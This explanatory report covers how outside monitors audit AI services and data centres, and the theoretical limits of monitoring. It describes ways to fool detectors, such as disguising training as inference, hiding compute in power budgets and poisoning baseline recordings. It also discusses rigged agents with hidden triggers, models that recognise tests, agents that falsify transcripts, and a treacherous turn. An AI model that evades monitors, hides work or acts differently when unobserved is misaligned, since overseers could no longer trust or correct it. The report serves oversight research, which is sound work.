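*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the official service with the reseller using facts that the model barely knows, or gets wrong in the same way every time. For example, a model might always say that a small railway station opened in 1887 when the right year is 1891. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. The auditor has the official service propose such questions, keeps the ones it answers consistently, and then asks the reseller the same questions.

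For GPT-5.4, Fang and colleagues kept 317 questions. When they asked the official service these questions again, 1.6% of its answers differed from the recorded ones. Because this rate may have been low by luck, they assume the true rate could be as high as about 4%. A reseller would therefore fail the test if roughly 20 or more of its 317 answers differed from the recorded ones.

Fang and colleagues tested their method on 16 models. It detected all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 honest trials, or in another 28 in September. If these 44 honest trials were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. When Fang and colleagues varied the standing instructions and temperature, their method made no mistakes, while MMD wrongly flagged 29 of 30 honest services. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting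 the cost of preparing the questions.

Partial substitution is harder to detect here too. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reached 95% power only when 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or 22% to 55% went to a model of the same class. The developer's service is also an imperfect reference. If the developer changes the model, a reseller that passes requests on honestly may start to fail the test, while one that switches to the new version at the same time will still match.

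#### What audits of resellers found

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven endpoints, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one.

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers by comparing the answers with the known response patterns of different models. Eleven endpoints failed and three more looked suspicious. If the failures reflect real substitutions, some of the 187 papers may attribute results to a model that didn't produce them.

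Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the same model will answer later requests, since a reseller can switch models at any time.

### Scheduled test queries

A monitor can look for such a switch by sending the same queries every hour or day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Because the reference is the service's own past behaviour, the method works for closed models and needs no cooperation from the provider.

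Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for MMD. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and the other two wouldn't give details, so it is unclear how many of the 37 were real.

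Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without using log-probabilities. They search for short inputs to which a model gives different answers even at a temperature of zero, because two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same answer.

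The monitor sends each of five such inputs three times and compares the results with 50 earlier answers. It needs several inputs because an unchanged model with a perfect tie between two tokens still gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. This happens on all five inputs only about 0.1% of the time.

In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Neither method can tell a new model from a change in the serving software, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to run a larger test.

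Both tests can miss faults that are brief or affect only some requests. In the early stage of Anthropic's misrouting, a monitor sending 15 queries a day would have had one misrouted only about once every eight days. A provider can also obstruct the tests, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

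Scheduled queries also test the service only on the monitor's own inputs. If a provider switches models only for long coding sessions, a test query of "x" will still go to the right model. The answers don't show what real users send either, so every test query could pass while an intruder used the company's account to write malware.

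## Can a data centre's AI work be checked from outside?

Test queries show how a service handles the monitor's own requests, but not what else its machines are doing. If two countries agreed to ban AI training runs above a certain size, each would want evidence that the other's data centres ran only the work they declared. The monitor, or verifier, would have to get that evidence without learning model weights or customers' conversations, because few operators would accept an inspection that gave those to a rival.

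*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into four checks:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- Known data centres did nothing else.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large hidden collection of chips.

A verifier can collect some evidence with little or no help from the operator, using satellite images, power measurements, and the size and timing of encrypted messages.

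### Satellite images show scale

AI chips produce so much heat that a large data centre needs rows of outdoor cooling units, which are hard to hide. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from these units, along with permits and hardware specifications. Epoch AI now covers 96 AI data centres, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts.

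Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. For a site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts and the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, so a verifier who measured the power correctly but guessed the wrong chips could badly misjudge the site's capacity.

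The images also don't show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site, but labels this as speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the estimates harder for others to repeat.

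### Power draw can show the kind of work

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a chip's power supply reveals what the chip is doing. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 25 non-AI workloads and 17 open-weight models that were either being trained or answering prompts (*inference*). A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on recordings of models it had not been trained on.

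Training is recognisable mainly because the program regularly updates the model's weights. Power draw dips briefly during each update because the speed of the chip's memory limits this step.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they trained a detector on the other three. These detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise trained only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts between stretches of inference, and was caught between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. But they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a new disguise.

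*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) shows that a similar classifier can use readings from the chip's own sensors. But software the operator controls reads those sensors and could send the verifier old readings. Using the verifier's own probe avoids this problem.

#### Learning what the declared work looks like

A verifier can also record the declared work in advance and treat anything else as suspicious, so it needs no examples of cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests this on one H200 with a small language model. During a test day, bursts of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes interrupted the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held across 100,000 chips, the verifier would get more than 11,000 false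 alarms an hour, so it would need to combine the evidence from many chips.

The method's weak point is the advance recording, the 340 five-second samples of declared work that the verifier used to set the alarm threshold. When 18 samples of training (90 seconds in total) were added to the recording, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that the monitor had failed.

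#### One meter for the whole building

Putting a probe next to each chip requires access to the inside of every server. A meter on the building's electricity supply would be easier to install and protect, but it would measure all the chips together.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre power meter. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and they draw less power during the exchange. With at least two readings a second, the simulated monitor detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

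An operator can blur this rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The best version of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a verifier watching for a full day still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal without slowing the training, but the verifier could then move the meter between the chips and the batteries.

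These results come from a model of a data centre's power use, not from a real data centre. The monitor detects a regular rhythm, so repetitive work other than training can also set it off.

#### How much work, not just what kind

An agreement that limits the size of training runs requires an estimate of how much computing took place. Power use is poor evidence of this because the energy used per operation varies. Even with the number format fixed, it varied by a factor of two on an Nvidia A100, depending mainly on the values the chip was multiplying.

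In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this variation to hide work. They ran a job with no hidden work on values that take a lot of energy to process. Then they ran the same number of declared operations on values that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden work. Both runs used the same total energy, but the hidden work came to as much as 41% of what the chip could do in that time. They calculate that hidden work can't exceed 116% of that capacity, even in the worst case. The figure can be above 100% because hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs faster than the declared one.

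If the verifier also reruns the declared work to measure how much energy it actually uses, the worst case falls to about 34%. But this requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which an outside verifier can't reliably learn with any current method. Under further assumptions about the kind of hidden work, the worst case falls to about 6%. A power meter is therefore much more useful to a verifier who can also check the declared work directly.

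### Encrypted traffic can reveal a topic

Encryption hides the text of a message but not its length or timing. Chatbots usually *stream* their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Someone who watches the connection can therefore record a long series of message sizes and the time between messages.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in the Microsoft study *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this series reveals what a user asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions once. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from sizes and times alone, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out of the training.

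Each classifier's score combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also estimate that an observer could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only 1 conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. They acknowledge that this projection goes beyond their data. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who found 20% of the real cases would flag about 13 innocent conversations for each real case found.

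Providers can weaken the signal. Adding random text to each message lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending dummy messages had a similar effect on another model, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models in that test. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the study's data collection had ended.

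This is an unreliable source of evidence for a verifier. It may reveal a broad topic, but not which model answered or whether the same chips were also training another model. It also reveals less whenever a provider improves its customers' privacy, and a verifier would have little reason to object to that.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A verifier can check the declared work itself if the operator cooperates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to do this using the building's data links. The operator of a secret training run has to get the model out of the building to use it elsewhere. If the verifier has a fingerprint of everything that leaves, it can later ask the operator to account for any part of that data.

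The procedure has six steps:

1. Inspectors monitor the site to make sure that every data link to the outside passes through a *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable.
2. The tap computes a hash of each group of messages, in both directions. Only the hashes go to the verifier, who stores them with the time of arrival.
3. The operator keeps the original data and a record of which prompts and answers each hash covers.
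4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them.
5. The operator sends the data behind those hashes to a separate facility that both sides trust. The facility checks that the data match the hashes, then runs the declared model on the prompts again and compares the answers.
6. The verifier learns whether each record passed, but never receives the text.

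Suppose each hash covers 150 one-token messages, and the model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and then another with 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to supply both prompts and both answers. The operator can't invent a more innocent conversation at this stage, because its hash wouldn't match the one the verifier already has.

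Enough successful checks would also suggest that the chips had little time left for other work, but only given a good estimate of how much work they could have done in total. Without that estimate, the operator could still run secret work whose results stay inside the building. The operator might also try to hide information in permitted traffic, which the design makes harder but doesn't completely prevent.

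Nobody has yet built or tested the complete device. Its main components, such as optical splitters and fast hashing chips, are already in commercial use, but a working device would still have to withstand attacks from specialists.

#### Avoiding a chip that both sides have to trust

The operator fears that the processor computing the hashes will send secrets to the verifier, while the verifier fears that it will produce false hashes. A processor that both sides trusted would solve this, but someone could have tampered with it during design or manufacture. The paper cites a survey that found no single technique sufficient to rule out tampering by a highly capable attacker.

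The proposed design uses *passive optical splitters* instead. A splitter divides the light in an optical fibre between two paths that carry the same signal, and it has no software or processor to tamper with. The verifier relies on its own hash processor, and a splitter on that processor's outgoing link gives the operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator can calculate the same hashes from the original data and confirm that the processor sends nothing else. Other components let light travel in only one direction, so the operator can't use the copy's path to alter what the verifier receives.

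A verifier might still try to guess the text behind the hashes. If each hash covered only one token and nothing else unpredictable, the verifier could decode every answer with a list of about 200,000 hashes, one for each token in a typical model's vocabulary. For ordinary text, a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. The paper therefore suggests putting at least 10 tokens in each message. Hashing 100 messages together would also solve the problem.

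### How many records does the verifier need to check?

The reasoning is the same as for random checks in AFTUNE, the system that reruns parts of a model's work. If the operator has misreported a share *p* of the records, the probability that *k* independent checks all land on honest ones is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one misreported record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With 3,200 checks and a misreported share of 0.1%, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

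| Share misreported | 320 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which records the verifier will pick, so the verifier should choose only after it has the hashes. It also has to count missing data as a failed check, because otherwise the operator could claim to have lost the records that would reveal a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes a similar principle in nuclear inspections, where a refusal to cooperate can be presumed to indicate a violation.

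The taps also have to capture all the traffic. If the operator has a cable without a tap, the traffic on it produces no hashes, so no number of checks will find it.

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, which makes the method attractive for very large data centres. But a small share of a large data centre's traffic can still be a lot of data. By the paper's upper estimate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. A secretly trained model of 1 terabyte would be less than a millionth of that. If the verifier spread 3,200 checks over the year, it would have about a 0.25% chance of picking any part of the model.

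The verifier would need about 4 million checks for a 96% chance. With 150 tokens per check, that is 600 million tokens, which the data centre in this example produces in three seconds. The replay would take more computation than this, because the facility also has to process the prompts and may have to regenerate whole answers. Even so, a verifier could probably run far more than 3,200 checks.

### When the replay gives a different answer

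The rounding differences that complicate AFTUNE's checks also affect the replay of whole answers. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The replayed answer then has a different hash, even if the operator did nothing wrong.

The facility can avoid some false accusations by using hashes only to check the operator's stored data and by allowing a tolerance in the recalculated numbers, as Jin and colleagues do. But any tolerance gives a dishonest operator some freedom to alter answers without failing the check.

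An exact replay would be better. The fingerprinting paper cites work showing that the same hardware, software and grouping of requests can already give results that are identical to the last bit. It also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has published software for running a leading model this way, supposedly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to record which requests the chips processed together, which software version they used and the random seeds. The facility would need the same type of chip, or software that imitates it accurately.

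### Other ways to verify an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six approaches that could each provide separate evidence:

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their own activity, for example with trusted execution environments | The verifier has to trust the chip's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
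| Network taps | Devices compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Many technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | They depend on how many people know, and how loyal those people are |
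| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The fingerprinting design is a type of network tap. It covers the links into and out of the building, while the report mainly considers the links between chips. Taps between chips could detect secret work even if its results never left the building, but they would have to handle much more data.

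*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours the simpler option of limiting the speed of those links. Inspectors might allow a group of 128 chips to exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but it couldn't efficiently join other groups in a large training run, because the chips would have to exchange updates to the whole model.

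Training requires far more data transfer than sending out generated text. As a rough estimate, 128 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, at 200 bytes per token, would send out about 51 megabytes of text a second. Updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once at that speed would take more than an hour, while a normal training run exchanges updates about once a second.

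This approach requires physical inspections but no access to the operator's code. It doesn't prevent a group from training a smaller model on its own 128 chips. Researchers are finding ways to train models with less communication between sites, which could make today's speed limits too high.

### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these devices can monitor a building that inspectors don't know about. Satellite images may help inspectors find one, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that also draws on news reports, permits and company disclosures. A government that wanted to keep a site secret would try to avoid all three.

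*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them at the factory and check later that they were still where they should be. Inspectors might also check a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. This works only if the secret key that identifies the chip stays inside it, because another device with the key could reply in its place.

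Tracking has to include fairly small sites. According to the report, several groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, and a country that wanted to break an agreement would have good reason to spread its chips out like this. Inspectors also need a reliable count of existing chips, some of which smugglers may have moved.

### Cost, time and prospects

Storage would be affordable. In the fingerprinting paper's example of 100,000 chips, the verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator up to 1,260 petabytes of data. At early 2026 prices, the operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This figure excludes the servers and staff needed to run the drives, but it also assumes a very wasteful format. Compressing the data and hashing more messages together could reduce the volume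 by several orders of magnitude.

By the paper's estimate, a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. A system that rival governments would rely on would take much longer. It would also need reliable physical monitoring of every site and replay facilities that both sides trust, neither of which is part of the design.

Both reports on international agreements are cautiously optimistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a plausible solution to every technical obstacle it identifies, but expects that countries could evade the approaches based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifying many agreements is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will. It also estimates that most of the methods it describes need years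 of research first.

There are good reasons to be more sceptical. The experiments on power draw used single chips or simulations, and the researchers acting as operators tried only a few disguises. A government with a large budget could try more. Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter alone can miss a large amount of hidden work. The fingerprinting design could reduce the amount missed, but only if every data link has a tap, and a verifier can't confirm that from the hashes.

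If countries signed an AI agreement next year, its verifiers would probably have to rely mainly on people. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras with existing technology, and governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. But countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable and secretive buildings.

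## What can no outside monitor establish?

Some of the gaps described so far are limits of present practice that money and engineering could reduce. For example, nobody has built the complete network tap for data centres, and rechecking a model's answer in protected hardware takes far longer than producing it. A limit of principle, by contrast, applies to every monitor that receives the same evidence, however fast its computers are.

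Two fields help distinguish these limits. Control theory studies when someone can work out a machine's hidden state from its outputs. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, studies which rules someone can conclusively check from a record of a running program.

### When two states look the same

A machine's *state* is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it does next. Sontag (1998), in *Mathematical Control Theory*, calls two states *distinguishable* if some sequence of inputs leads to different outputs depending on which state the machine started in. A machine is *observable* if every two different states are distinguishable.

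Watching over time is sometimes enough to distinguish two hidden states that initially give the same reading. In one of Sontag's examples, a meter shows the square of a hidden number, so it reads 1 whether the number is 1 or −1. The hidden number increases at a rate equal to its own square. After half a unit of time, a number that started at 1 has reached 2 and the meter reads 4, while a number that started at −1 has reached about −0.67 and the meter reads about 0.44.

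In linear systems, where the effects of the starting state and the inputs add up, a monitor that only watches can distinguish any two states that it could distinguish by choosing the inputs. Sontag shows that this does not hold for nonlinear systems in general, and an AI agent is nonlinear.

Suppose the company's coding agent is either clean or rigged, and the security team wants to know which:

| State | Ordinary request | Request that contains a trigger phrase |
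|---|---|---|
| Clean | Does the work | Does the work |
| Rigged | Does the work in exactly the same way | Uploads the customer database |

A rigged agent and a clean one produce the same outputs until the trigger phrase arrives. If the team thought there was a 1% chance that the agent was rigged, a record of a million ordinary requests without the phrase should leave that estimate at 1%. The record helps a little if the phrase might have come up by accident. If it appears in one request in a million and the agent has handled 100,000 requests without incident, there is still about a 90% chance that the phrase hasn't come up, so the estimate falls only to about 0.9%.

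A test query can distinguish the two states. If the team suspects a particular phrase, it can send the phrase to an isolated copy of the agent and check the response. But if the trigger could be any ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,500 years. The states are still distinguishable in Sontag's sense, but the team has no practical way to find the input that distinguishes them.

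A hash of the model's weights can also help. If someone rigged the agent by altering the weights, comparing their hash with the one the developer published would reveal the change before the agent handles any requests. The comparison would not reveal rigging that the developer did before publishing the hash.

*On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) describes a finding by Goldwasser and colleagues that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full (white-box) access to the classifier's code. White-box access therefore can't guarantee that a monitor will find every backdoor, although the result doesn't prove that someone could hide one equally well in a coding agent.

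#### Tests that destroy evidence

Sontag also describes a machine with four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and two inputs, *u* and *v*. Its output shows only whether it is in one of the states *a* and *b* or one of the states *c* and *d*. Input *u* moves both *a* and *b* to the same state, erasing the difference between them, and input *v* does the same to *c* and *d*. No fixed sequence of inputs can therefore identify every starting state. A tester who reads the output first can identify the starting state by sending *v* if the machine is in *a* or *b* and *u* if it is in *c* or *d*.

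A test query can similarly disturb the conversation it is meant to examine, because it becomes part of the text the model reads. If the operator allows it, the monitor can avoid this by running each test on a fresh copy of the saved session. But no finite number of tests can rule out every alternative, because there is always some other possible system that would give the same answers to those tests and behave differently on a later input.

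### Which rules can a record settle?

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart allow a monitor three verdicts on a partial record of a run. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the rule, "false" if every possible continuation would break it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

No finite record can confirm the rule that an agent never deletes the backup. One recorded deletion settles the verdict as false, but after a year without one the verdict is still inconclusive, because the agent could delete the backup tomorrow. A rule is called a *safety property* if a finite record can always refute it when a program breaks it. A rule is called a *co-safety property* if a finite record can always confirm it when a program satisfies it. An example is the rule that the agent eventually runs the tests, which one test run confirms but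 no finite record can refute.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the example of a rule that something must happen infinitely often, which a monitor can never confirm or refute. The same is true of the rule "The agent eventually answers every request." An unanswered request may still get an answer later, and an agent that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one.

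| Rule | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes the backup | Yes | No |
| The agent eventually runs the tests | No | Yes |
| The agent eventually runs the tests and never deletes the backup | Only by showing a deletion | No |
| The agent eventually answers every request | No | No |
| The agent answers every request within a minute | Yes | No |

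Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks proposed a test for whether monitoring is still worthwhile, and *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) applies it to a run in progress. A rule is *monitorable* after a given record if some finite continuation could still confirm or refute it. Only the fourth rule in the table fails this test. *Runtime Verification* (2026) proves that every safety and co-safety property passes, and that some other rules do too. The third rule in the table is one of these other rules. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) labels rules that a finite record can refute separately from rules that it can confirm, which is useful for a security team because it mostly wants to catch violations.

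An outside monitor can lose the ability to check an agent's compliance during a run. For example, an agent might be required never to delete the backup in read-only mode, and to eventually answer every request in full mode. Before the operator chooses a mode, the monitor might still be able to tell from a later record whether the agent followed these rules, but once the operator chooses full mode, no later record can be enough to tell.

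As the last row of the table shows, adding a deadline turns a promise that no record can settle into one that a record can show was broken. A company that wants a useful monitor should therefore write deadlines into its rules.

Some monitors replace "inconclusive" with a more informative verdict. The scheme in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) labels a safety property "presumably true" if the program hasn't broken it, and a co-safety property "presumably false" if the program hasn't yet satisfied it. These labels are easier to read on a dashboard, but they don't add any evidence.

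All these limits concern open-ended promises. Once a session has ended, a complete record can confirm that the agent did not delete the backup during it.

#### The backup on the company's server

The theory of monitorability assumes that the record contains the events the rule is about. Observability is a way to check that assumption.

Suppose the backup is on the same server as the coding agent, and the security team has only the network gateway's logs. Deleting a local file sends nothing over the network, so the logs look the same whether or not the agent deleted the backup. If the agent breaks the rule against deleting the backup, the team can't prove it from these logs.

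A record of system calls would supply the missing signal, and so would an hourly test in which the monitor requests a randomly chosen part of the backup and compares its hash with one stored earlier. The monitor could then detect a deletion, but it still couldn't rule out a future one. To do that, the company has to remove the agent's permission to delete the backup.

### Does undecidability rule out monitoring?

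Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, present a mathematical argument that nobody can perfectly contain a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They start from the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can solve this for all programs and inputs. The problem is therefore *undecidable*. The rest of the argument has four steps:

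1. Suppose a checker called Harm could take any program and input and always say correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T stops.
4. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

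Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, including ones like HaltHarm. If so, no single method could always decide correctly whether to let the superintelligence act.

The theorem's definition of containment requires a method that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A checker could block everything it can't prove safe without contradicting the theorem, but it would also block some harmless programs.

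The main reply is that the theorem is about all possible programs and inputs, whereas a security team has one agent and a finite list of actions to judge. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and deletes the backup if it finds one. To predict whether the program will ever delete the backup, someone would have to settle the conjecture. A monitor that reviews each deletion before it happens can refuse this deletion without settling the conjecture.

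The theorem also proves less about superintelligence than the title suggests. The same argument shows that nobody can write a perfect harm checker for programs in an ordinary programming language, yet companies monitor such programs every day with some success.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that some programs are predictable and that the best realistic result is an error rate that is very small but never zero. They also note that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident in practice that these won't cause a disaster. But they doubt this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, which would adapt as it learned and take the state of the world as its input. Proofs of correctness work only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains.

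That doubt is reasonable, but it depends more on how capable such a system would be than on the halting problem. The acceptable error rate also depends on the stakes. A monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 harmful actions would be excellent if the company could repair the damage, but might not be good enough if the damage were permanent.

#### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is "unmonitorable" for many other reasons, but he uses the word differently from Pnueli and Zaks. He uses monitoring to mean predicting an AI system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before they appear, and argues that nobody can do this reliably for some capabilities.

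His argument that people react too slowly to supervise a fast AI system doesn't rule out using a program as the monitor. He replies that a less capable AI monitor might not understand the system it is watching, which is a more serious problem. He also compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but doesn't identify a mechanism that would make the comparison hold. His claim that emergent properties can't be detected in advance "by definition" assumes what he needs to prove.

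His best argument draws on Ganguli and colleagues, who observed that a model may have abilities that remain unknown until someone happens to give it an input that reveals them. This is the same problem as with the trigger phrase, except that nobody planted the input.

A monitor can sometimes catch an agent using a capability that nobody predicted. For example, system records can show the security team that the agent has broken into another server. But the team loses the chance to prepare, and if the agent does something harmful that no rule covers, the monitor may record every step without raising an alarm.

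Yampolskiy suggests several partial remedies, including keeping a full log of an AI system's thoughts and actions from the start, so that investigators can re-examine it later with better tools. He quotes an argument by Turchin that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so an early log might contain the decision itself. This would work only if the logged reasoning was readable and complete at that point, but chains of thought often leave out things that influenced the model.

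### Behaviour that changes under observation

An AI system may also act differently when it detects that someone is watching. Yampolskiy quotes Hendrycks and Mazeika, who compare this to Volkswagen programming its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. Testers could measure those emissions accurately and still learn little about how the cars performed on the road.

Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected an evaluation. They also cite a warning by Balesni and colleagues that models might appear cooperative under observation and pursue other goals when they are unlikely to be caught.

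There is better evidence that models can recognise tests than that they behave worse outside them. To show that they behave worse, researchers have to record what a model does when it believes nobody is recording. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that the model could sometimes evade a monitor when told to, but not whether it would do so without being told. The agents that broke into Hugging Face provide more direct evidence, since they tried to falsify their own transcripts.

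Even an imperfect ability to recognise tests can badly distort the results. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the sessions it thinks are unwatched and in none of the others. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of them (5% of 2%). A team that ran 1,000 tests would expect to see one bad session and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the agent assumes that nobody is watching its real work, it will misbehave in 2% of those sessions, 20 times the rate in the tests.

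#### Why a separate machine doesn't solve this

Moving the monitor to another machine protects it from tampering but doesn't stop the agent from noticing it is being observed. The agent may find a collector among the running processes or recognise the gateway's certificate. A passive network tap leaves no such traces on the host, but a test query has to reach the model as input and may look artificial. A model may also assume it is being watched because it learned from its training data that companies monitor agents.

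If an agent could always tell when it was being observed, no monitor could establish, even in principle, how it behaves unobserved. This limit doesn't apply if the agent can't tell at all, because its behaviour then can't depend on whether it is observed. Testers can therefore improve their evidence by making test queries resemble real work.

The company can also monitor all real work. If the monitoring has no gaps, an agent that behaves well whenever it is watched will behave well all the time. A harder case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates until it is powerful enough to act against people openly. Until then, its behaviour could be identical to that of an AI that will always cooperate. If so, no one could tell the two apart from records of that behaviour, although evidence from inside the model might show a difference.

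### What lies beyond any record of the host

Even a complete and accurate record of a host covers only that host. If someone copied an AI model's weights before monitoring began, the copy could be running anywhere, and nothing on the original machine would show it. One participant in NIST's workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

Effects on people can be just as hard to find. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues, who ask how incident reports can capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. Suppose an AI assistant raises its users' chance of making a bad financial decision in a given year from 5% to 5.2%. Among 100,000 users, that is 200 extra bad decisions, but no single conversation would show which ones the assistant caused. Even a comparison with 100,000 similar people who didn't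 use the assistant would only just distinguish the effect from chance.

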